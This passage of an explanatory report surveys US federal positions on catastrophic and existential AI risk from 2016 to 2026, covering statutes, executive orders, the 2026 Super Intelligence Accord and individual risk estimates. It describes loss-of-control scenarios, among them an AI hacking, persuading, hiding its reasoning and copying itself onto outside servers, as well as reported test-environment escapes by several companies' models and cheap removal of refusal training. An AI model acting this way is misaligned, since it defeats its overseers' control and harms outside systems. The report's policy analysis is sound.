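# US federal government positions on AI catastrophic and existential risk, and whether any official body has put a number on it

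## Who speaks for the federal government, and what its texts mean by catastrophic and existential risk

The US federal government has many times since 2016 addressed the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe, in presidential orders, agency reports and congressional hearings. No public federal document found as of December 2026 gives an official probability that AI will cause human extinction. Congress ordered expert estimates of existential risk in 2022, but the researchers the government commissioned gave no figure for AI.

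Agencies do classified work on AI, so outsiders can't rule out a secret estimate of the risk. It is also hard to tell which public statements commit a federal institution. Newspapers, and sometimes scholars, attribute statements by a senator, a Pentagon official or a contractor to "the government". In the strict sense, an official position is a statement that a federal institution has adopted under its own authority, not a study it only commissioned or a view that one of its officials expressed personally.

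### From statute to offhand remark

A statute carries the most weight. Both houses of Congress pass it, the President normally signs it, and it stands until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. The most important one here is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (GCRMA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill. Its definitions are in the emergency management chapter of the U.S. Code, the compiled text of federal law, at Title 6, section 821. An online copy, *§821 Definitions*, still included them in September 2026.

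An executive order binds the agencies under the President and lasts only as long as presidents want it to. President Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump's own order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, includes an explicit statement of policy: "It is the policy of the United States to promote AI innovation and security" (Federal Register, 2026). The rest of that sentence concerns work with private companies, defenses against outside threats and the theft of American inventions, and does not mention extinction.

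Agencies also publish reports as their own work. The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range analysis for the intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) says that this was the first report in a series going back to the 1990s to describe existential risk, and that the Council called such threats "low-probability, high-impact events". That phrase gives a rough judgment of likelihood, in words and for the whole class of events. A report like this gives the view of the body that issued it, which the President or another agency may not share.

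The findings in the report by Willis and colleagues belong to the RAND researchers who wrote it, unless the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopts them. RAND is a nonprofit research organization that runs a federally funded research center for DHS, meaning a private body under long-term federal contract to give independent analysis. DHS paid for the report as input for the assessment that the GCRMA requires, but the opening pages carry a disclaimer that the results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy". Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, a favorable review for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, described the report as the US government's first assessment of its kind, which is right only about who requested and paid for it.

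How closely congressional testimony reflects a government position depends on the witness. The President's budget office normally reviews an agency head's written statement beforehand, so the statement comes close to an administration position. A private witness does not speak for any part of the government. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI could go badly wrong. His warning went into the hearing record but did not commit any senator to a position.

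Remarks are the weakest evidence, though they usually get the most attention. When reporters asked President Trump about AI and extinction on 10 September 2026, he said of concerns, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). His worry was losing the race with China. On 4 December he conceded that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Unlike other officials, a president can turn a remark into policy by signing a document, but until he does, neither answer gives an agency an assessment to work from.

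The same caution applies to statements by lower-ranking officials. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Pentagon officials dismissed the extinction warnings as a recurring panic over data centers. Neither the dismissal nor the warnings were a risk assessment. Giella also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in early December, but the legal power to declare one belongs to the President.

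About 18 federal bodies are relevant to this subject, some because they deal with AI and others because they measure rare disasters or advise those who do.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the President on science and technology from inside the White House |
| National Security Council | Coordinates foreign and defense policy for the President |
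| Office of Management and Budget | Prepares the President's budget, reviews major regulations and tells agencies how to weigh costs and benefits |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Handles domestic threats; its Secretary must deliver the assessment under the GCRMA |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Plans for and responds to disasters, as part of DHS; coordinates the assessment with the Secretary |
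| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Defends civilian federal networks and helps the owners of power grids, pipelines and the like |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Writes technical standards and voluntary guidance, in the Commerce Department |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests frontier models, the most capable AI systems; formerly the US AI Safety Institute, also in Commerce |
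| Department of Defense | Runs the armed forces; also calls itself the Department of War since September 2025 |
| National Security Agency | Intercepts foreign communications and protects classified systems; leads the secret testing of AI models under the June 2026 order |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies and houses the National Intelligence Council |
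| Department of State | Conducts diplomacy, including talks on AI and arms control |
| Department of Energy | Runs the national laboratories and looks after the nuclear stockpile |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Licenses civilian reactors and estimates the odds of accidents at them |
| NASA | Explores space and tracks asteroids that might hit the Earth |
| Government Accountability Office | Audits federal programs for Congress |
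| Congressional Research Service | Briefs members of Congress and takes no side on bills |

### How AI could bring about a catastrophe

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, Andrew Reddie and two colleagues suggest asking anyone with a policy proposal which danger it addresses: accident, adversarial misuse, or loss of control over autonomous systems. Most of the federal discussion falls into these three categories.

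In cases of misuse, a person or state already wants to do harm, and an AI system supplies the skill they lack. Someone who hopes to start an epidemic has to choose a pathogen, obtain the materials, produce the pathogen and keep it alive. A model that answers questions as a good laboratory scientist would makes each step easier. According to FAS, AI shortens the work of a cyberattack, from first scouting a network to writing code that exploits its weak points, so fewer people can attack more targets. The damage can then spread across networks to hospitals or the power supply.

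The worst accidents, where nobody intends the harm, involve armed forces. Suppose two nuclear powers use AI to read sensor data during a crisis, and one system mistakes an exercise for an attack. The officers act on the warning because they have only minutes to decide and the system has usually been right before.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, described how this could happen quickly in a TIME essay, summarized by the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026). He argued that a superintelligent system would need four skills to kill everyone: hacking, to take over computers and move between them; persuasion, to get people to act for it; hiding its thoughts; and planning, so that many copies can work together. AI companies already train for abilities close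 to these.

FAS describes how human control may also shrink gradually as institutions build AI deeper into their decision-making, especially where time is short. This could happen without an AI escaping or anyone intending harm. People would still sign off on decisions but would no longer be able to judge them.

National security analysts often break risk down as threat × vulnerability × consequence, a formula that the fuller FAS report, *Converging Risks*, also uses. Threat is who might act and why, vulnerability is where systems can fail, and consequence is how bad the result would be. Because the terms multiply, a government can lower the risk by reducing any one of them, for example by patching a hospital's computers even if it can't deter the hacker. The formula suits misuse well but loss of control less well, because "who might act and why" then has to cover a machine whose aims nobody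 can determine with confidence, and an accident has no hostile actor.

The routes can also combine. For example, a criminal could steal a model, strip out its safeguards and then lose control of it. Willis and colleagues deal with this by separating AI's effects on existing dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, from harms specific to AI, including "human disempowerment". This affects any estimate of AI risk, because counting an AI-designed virus under pandemics lowers the figure for AI without reducing the total risk.

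### The definitions in the U.S. Code

Congress defined existential risk narrowly in section 821 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The definition excludes any outcome short of extinction, whatever its cause.

Global catastrophic risk is broader and vaguer. The law defines it as "the risk of events or incidents consequential enough to significantly harm or set ...". Congress put no number on "significantly", such as a death toll, a loss of output or a time to recovery, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether a scenario meets the definition without either misreading the law.

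A further term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", has its own definition, which doesn't quite match the other two combined. It covers "threats that with varying likelihood may produce consequences severe enough" to lead either to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or to "significant harm to human civilization". Congress borrowed an older definition of critical infrastructure, which concerns systems vital to the United States. Under a literal reading, a threat that could wreck the American power grid but leave the rest of the world unharmed would therefore count as "global", though Congress probably didn't intend that.

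The same paragraph gives a list of examples that doesn't name AI. The list runs from pandemics and nuclear war to supervolcanoes and ends with intentional or accidental threats from "emerging technologies". Willis and colleagues explain in a footnote that they took this to mean AI and synthetic biology. That interpretation is sensible, and hardly anyone would contest it now, but Pielke lists AI among the subjects that Congress requested without mentioning that this depends on interpretation.

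The least severe event on the scale is the "catastrophic incident", a disaster with "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage", mass evacuations or severe disruption "in an area", and a bad hurricane would qualify.

### The wider scholarly sense, and the language of control

Scholars mostly use "existential risk" more broadly than Congress did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work started much of the modern field, sorted risks by how many people they reach and how badly they affect them. Willis and colleagues explain that the thinning of the ozone layer was global but endurable, a genocide is local but terminal for its victims, and an existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom included the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord later defined existential risks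 as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes an unrecoverable collapse and an inescapable worldwide tyranny. The United Nations' disaster-reduction office also counts both extinction and an "irreversible end of development".

The scholarly definition covers more futures than the legal one, with one exception. If humans died out but intelligent machines survived and flourished, that would fit the legal definition exactly. Some people make the odd argument that it would not fit Bostrom's, because intelligent life from Earth would have survived with its potential intact.

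The narrower, legal sense is more practical because extinction could in principle be verified, whereas Willis and colleagues concede that nobody may know in advance whether a collapse would be permanent. But it leaves out much of what worries AI researchers. Officials often use the term in neither sense. Lloyd Austin, as Secretary of Defense, called climate change existential, while the RAND report, in Pielke's summary, did not identify it as an existential risk.

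Biden's 2023 executive order defined a kind of AI system, the "dual-use foundation model", but did not define catastrophe. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), is useful in many settings, and is very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of how a model could pose such a risk: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and, in the Federal Register text, "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

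Those words brought loss of control into a presidential order. The definition doesn't specify who does the evading, but the natural reading is the model itself. A model also met the definition if somebody could easily modify it to show such abilities, and safeguards did not exempt it. Paul Scharre explained why in an annotated copy of the order from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), where he noted that further training can often remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests for a few hundred dollars.

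The GCRMA definitions concern outcomes for civilization or the species, while the order's definition concerned a model's capabilities and the national harm they could cause. A model could meet the order's definition without making a catastrophe likely, so meeting it did not indicate how likely one was.

In September 2026, Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella reports that in the order the term has the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations toward goals people have set. A spam filter would probably qualify. Outside government, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect well beyond the human one, so federal uses of the term are easy to misread. The term also has the broad sense in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which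 six companies signed the same month, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, their newsletter on AI safety. The order does not amend statutes, so the wording of section 821 has not changed.

### Three cases

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a virus that kills a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people. This is a global catastrophe under the U.S. Code on any reasonable reading of "significantly harm". It is not an existential risk in law, and it isn't one for Bostrom or Ord either if the survivors rebuild. Pielke quotes a passage in which the RAND researchers cite a stricter threshold, 25 percent of the population, for a catastrophic health risk from climate change, and remark that this would be ten times as deadly as the 1918 influenza. By the same arithmetic, the virus would be four times as deadly as that influenza and still fall short of the threshold.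 Few people would accept a definition of catastrophe that excludes such a virus, which is perhaps an argument for Congress's vagueness.

Suppose that over some decades AI systems come to run governments, companies and armies, and people permanently lose any means of taking back control, but nobody dies. For Bostrom and Ord, this is an existential catastrophe if it prevents humanity from reaching its potential. Under federal law it is not an existential risk, because everyone is still alive. Whether it is a global catastrophic risk depends on the meaning of "harm or set back". A lawyer could argue that losing self-government is the gravest setback a civilization can suffer. Another could reply that if people are healthier and richer than before, civilization is under new control but has not been set back. I think most readers would agree that the first argument is stronger, but the text doesn't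 settle the question.

The last case is a single system that escapes and does limited damage. A model copies itself to rented servers outside its developer's network, hides the copies, and disrupts a regional hospital system for a week before engineers find and delete it. Section 821 doesn't cover this case, because civilization is unharmed at the global scale and the damage is probably too small even for a "catastrophic incident". Biden's order did describe this sort of model, at least if it escaped by deception; a model that escaped through an ordinary software bug would fit the wording less well. Safety researchers would treat the episode as a serious warning, because a more capable system might be harder to find. Section 821 is about outcomes, so it covers the danger only when the harm is large, and Biden's order, which looked at capabilities, is no longer in force.

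### What people mean by P(doom)

Most of the percentages in public debate come from individuals. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as slang among AI researchers and has no agreed definition, so a figure means little unless the person giving it specifies the event and the time span.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, thinks it more than 10% likely that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance over the same period "not unreasonable", as Constantin reports. In the TIME essay, Irving put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at roughly 50%. Irving said the figure was not precise, and the summary in *Media Monitor* gives no timeframe for it.

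The size of a risk estimate depends a lot on the time span it covers. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 1% a year, and about 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³). If almost all the danger instead falls in the few years when AI first surpasses people, the ten-year and thirty-year figures could be nearly equal. The estimate depends just as much on which outcomes it includes. Someone who counts permanent disempowerment as doom will give a higher figure than someone with the same beliefs who counts only extinction.

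People can also take the danger seriously without putting a number on it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many leading researchers signed, says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" but gives no probability.

None of these people spoke for a US federal body, and Irving's former employer was British. A private estimate could still become part of an official one. Under section 823 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The Secretary could ask people like Hubinger and Hinton to estimate the risk of the same event over the same period, and publish the result under the department's name.

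## What the White House has said, from 2016 to 2026

Ten White House documents from the past decade are relevant to the danger of an AI catastrophe, and none gives a probability. The closest to one is a judgment about timing that a committee made in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency.

### 2016: extinction as a problem for later

In October 2016 a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, through which the President coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described how machines might design ever more intelligent successors until they far surpassed human intelligence. In the pessimistic version, humans would lose control of their destiny or end up "extinct at worst".

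The committee did not estimate how likely the bad outcome was. It agreed with most experts in industry that "General AI", a system as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. It advised that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

The committee argued that in the near term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: fix the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and pay for research on the longer-term ones. Its advice therefore did not depend on extinction being improbable.

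The argument holds only while superintelligence is far off. Once it is a few years away, whether a government believes the fears will affect whether it wants to inspect models before release or slow their development. The estimate of "decades" also looks outdated. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in late 2026 that superintelligence is coming soon and found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

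The 2016 report contained only recommendations, so later presidents had nothing to revoke. Obama took the same position in an interview with *Wired* that month. He said he had told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry more about hostile people breaking into computer systems. Trump's first order on AI, in February 2019, covered research money, data, standards and worker training, but did not address catastrophic risk.

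### 2023 and 2024: promises, then reporting duties

In June 2023, Joe Biden told graduates of the Air Force Academy that some scientists who had visited him were very worried that AI could overtake human thinking and planning, but he did not say he shared their worry.

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated. They promised to have testers inside and outside the company attack new models before release. The testers were to check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, control physical equipment or copy itself. Self-copying matters mostly for loss of control, since a criminal can copy a file without the model's help. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, according to The Verge's *More companies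 commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

The commitments included no estimate of the likelihood of disaster and no penalty for breaking them. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering much the same issues took effect. Congress has not enacted such rules, so by their own terms the commitments still apply, though the administration that negotiated them has left office.

Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, went further by making some requirements compulsory. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry. Companies training what the order defined as "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until the department wrote its own technical criteria, this applied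 to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, presumably because a much smaller model can help design a pathogen.

These thresholds let the government act without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Officials only needed a count of operations, which companies can provide. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers get more capability from the same amount of computation.

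The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and the order started work on how companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen purchases. It did not mention extinction. Its opening section listed risks to national security alongside fraud, discrimination and lost jobs.

Officials were blunter abroad. In London on 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons could endanger the very existence of humanity. She also argued that "existential" should describe the experience of an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. This sense of the word differs from the legal and scholarly ones, and no single probability could cover all three.

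The same day, the United States joined more than two dozen governments in the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It is probably the plainest statement about catastrophic AI risk that the executive branch has endorsed, and it covers accidents and loss of control as well as misuse. But the declaration was a political text without legal force, and it said such harm was possible without indicating how likely it was.

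Biden's last major document was a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, a directive to the defense and intelligence agencies. It told the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could carry out malicious behavior autonomously or automate the building of other models with such abilities. Automating that work would be the first step toward machines that build better machines, which the 2016 committee had described as speculation. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from the President's decisions to start or stop the use of nuclear weapons.

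Neither text estimated how likely these risks were. It is unclear from the public record whether the memorandum is still in effect. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

### 2025 to June 2026: dominance first

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". This order does not mention catastrophe. It told officials to find and undo agency actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

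The President's later account of this is slightly inaccurate. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order aimed at differing state laws, he wrote that he had ended "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" under Executive Order 14179, but the revocation came in the earlier order. The wording shows that the administration regarded Biden's reporting duties as an attack on the industry, without acknowledging that they addressed a danger.

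Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States declined to sign the summit's joint statement.

The United States also distanced itself from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by about a hundred experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which grew out of the Bletchley meeting. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. It gave no figure for the likelihood. The United States had taken part in the panel of governments behind that edition but withheld its support from the second, published in February 2026, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. That could mean that the administration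 disagreed with the science, or only that it disliked international panels.

In July 2025 the White House published the plan Trump had ordered, *Winning the Race* (2025), usually known as the AI Action Plan. It opens with a quotation from the President that calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Most of the plan concerns building data centers, removing regulation and selling American technology abroad. It describes AI as too important to "smother in bureaucracy".

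Parts of the plan nevertheless resemble Biden administration policy. The plan says the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It proposes that the government evaluate frontier models for those risks, and that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It also says that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and recommends research on how to understand and control such systems. The statement about national security risks is about as close as the plan comes to a forecast. The plan does not mention extinction or any scenario in which people permanently lose control of AI.

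The plan remains the administration's policy as of December 2026. Like the 2016 report, it consists mostly of recommendations, which agencies carry out under existing powers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) lists the plan among the President's achievements, along with a July 2025 order against ideological bias in the models that agencies use. The list begins with his elimination of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies.

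That fact sheet accompanied Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which restored some of what he had removed. The order mainly concerns cybersecurity and asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The requested access period is about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In the order's purpose section, Trump attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

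The examination is voluntary. The order does not authorize "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

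Warner had a point about where policy was heading, but Biden's order required companies above the threshold to report their test results, while Trump's, which is still in force, lets companies decline to take part. Neither president gave a likelihood of catastrophe to justify his choice.

### September 2026

In the second week of September, researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and one of them resigned. When reporters asked Trump about his concerns as he left Dallas on Thursday 10 September, he said "No, I don't have any", then added that the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it failed to "win AI". He put the American lead over China at about a year, according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026).

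By Sunday, Trump was blaming the alarm on "very negative forces", according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The day before, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on AI companies to slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him.

On Monday 14 September, Trump responded in a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", and compared it with the investigation into his 2016 campaign's ties to Russia and with his first impeachment. He said the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to a Reuters report published by Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), he also asked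 why AI companies wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

Calling the danger a hoax is a stronger claim than having no concerns, because it alleges that somebody invented the danger, not just that it is small or absent. Trump offered no evidence for either claim and cited no agency assessment. The posts are the closest a president has come to stating a likelihood of AI extinction, which they imply is roughly zero, but they were social media remarks that didn't direct anyone to act.

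One of the same posts is hard to reconcile with the others. In it, Trump wrote that his administration had stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'". He didn't say what those things were, but by taking credit for preventing dangerous conduct by an AI company, he conceded that such conduct is possible.

On 29 September, fifteen days after the hoax posts, he met the heads of the companies at the White House and signed a safety agreement.

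### The Accord and its four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, with signatures on a second page, and Trump published both on Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which later announcements list under SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed Biden's commitments in 2023, are not among the six.

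Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up "four layers of controls and auditing". These promises initially had no dates. On Thursday 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on a timetable, which the White House posted on X that evening. Stan (2026) reproduces the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the dates correspond to the layers as follows.

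| Layer in the Accord | What the company should do | What it agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
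| Internal checking team | Verify that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

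"Alignment" in the first row means whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. With that term and the clause on hacking, the document covers loss of control without naming it. The hacking clause also responds to earlier incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar escapes from testing.

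The external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers sends the findings to a federal agency, whereas under Biden's order test results went to the Commerce Department. Stan points out that the December timetable sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company that only "aims" to convene its board committee also doesn't break its commitment if the meeting is late.

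Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a deadline carries no penalty. Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, they create no regulatory requirement.

The President signed the Accord, which gives it more weight than a remark, but it directs no agency, and the companies made all the promises in it. It gives no probabilities.

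The White House's AI task force may produce something closer to an assessment. Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted its charter by the middle of the month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The group has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which would be around the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, its report could grade likelihoods in words, as intelligence agencies do. But the group is also meant to prevent overregulation, according to the same headline, which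 suggests that nobody should count on such grading.

### "Artificial" becomes "Super"

Also on 29 September, Trump signed the order renaming AI "super intelligence", which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He had raised the idea at the United Nations the week before, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then ran an online poll in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior" intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the order cites no other consultation.

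The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy papers. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the requirement that agencies "will not acknowledge" the old term where the order applies, but the order sets no date for the switch. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, although Trump had called people who don't use the new term "the enemy".

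The 2016 committee used "superintelligence" only for a hypothetical machine that might escape human control. Readers won't be able to tell from the title whether a future federal report on the risks of Super Intelligence is about human extinction or errors in a benefits office.

### Whether the words and the paperwork agree

Trump's dismissals and his signature do not necessarily conflict. A person can think it absurd that AI will end humanity and still want companies to stop their models from breaking into other people's computers. The Accord did not reverse his opposition to regulation either. In June, September and December, the administration consistently asked companies for safeguards but declined to require them.

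Read literally, the posts dismiss "all other things bad" as a hoax, which would include the biological and chemical threats that the Accord asks companies to watch for. If those threats were a hoax, there would be no need for auditors. Even allowing for exaggeration, the narrower claim that AI taking over is a hoax fits poorly with a demand that boards of directors oversee alignment. The two can be reconciled, since a misaligned model can also do small but expensive harm, such as deleting a customer's records. But the President still asked for protection against the early stages of a process whose final stage he calls a hoax.

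The administration defends its approach chiefly by pointing to China. It argues that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead, and that this would be worse than the dangers people warn about. Comparing the two risks requires some idea of the size of each. Trump said the country might lose a lead of "a year", and he treated the danger from AI as zero, in which case no slowdown is worth any loss. If the danger is even a few percent, the answer depends on how much of it a slowdown would remove and how bad a Chinese lead would be. The administration has published no estimate of either.

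Critics can also question the premise. Trump wrote on 14 September that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. Reuters reported this alongside an article published the day before by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who warned that AI endangered the country's security. Chen was mostly worried about foreign powers and American hacking models, so his article doesn't prove that Beijing wants to slow down, but it is some evidence that China has its own fears about AI. If the US lead really is a year, some of that year could go into testing. Agreed limits would be another way to slow down without falling behind, but within days of the Accord, Trump turned down calls to cooperate, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

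The other defense is that companies can police themselves. They understand their own systems best and, as Huang said at the signing, "Safety is how trust is earned." David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the Accord as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes both reactions. It also describes a *New York Times* report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal team of the kind the Accord requires would have raised the alarm, and executives would have ignored it. The outside auditor and the board committee are meant to prevent this, but critics of self-regulation doubt they can when the company hires the auditor and appoints the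 committee.

Anthropic described the risk more openly to investors than the Accord does to the public. Basu cites a Reuters report on the company's leaked prospectus, in which Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company has legal reasons to tell investors about every danger it can think of, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the danger is. But it shows that Anthropic, which signed the Accord, considered extinction a risk worth putting in writing in the same month that the President called it a hoax.

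The Obama committee argued in 2016 that the right policy was nearly the same whether or not the fears were justified. On that view, a president can scoff at extinction and ask for good safeguards in the same month. This is a better defense than any Trump has used, but in 2026 the policies are no longer nearly the same. People who take the danger seriously want mandatory testing, a slower pace or a deal with China, and Trump has rejected all three.

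## What federal agencies have assessed

Presidents have left most of the technical work on AI dangers to federal agencies. In its 2023 framework for managing AI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the size of its consequences. By that definition, agencies have published very little about catastrophic AI risk. They have mostly published measurements of what AI models can do.

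An agency can know a lot about a model's abilities while knowing almost nothing about how dangerous it is. For example, laboratory staff can find out whether a model could help a terrorist group design a virus by asking it to try. But they can't test the model to find out how likely a group is to use that help in the next ten years, because that depends on who wants to, who has a laboratory and whom the police catch. The number of deaths would depend on the virus and on how fast governments respond.

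### What CAISI tests

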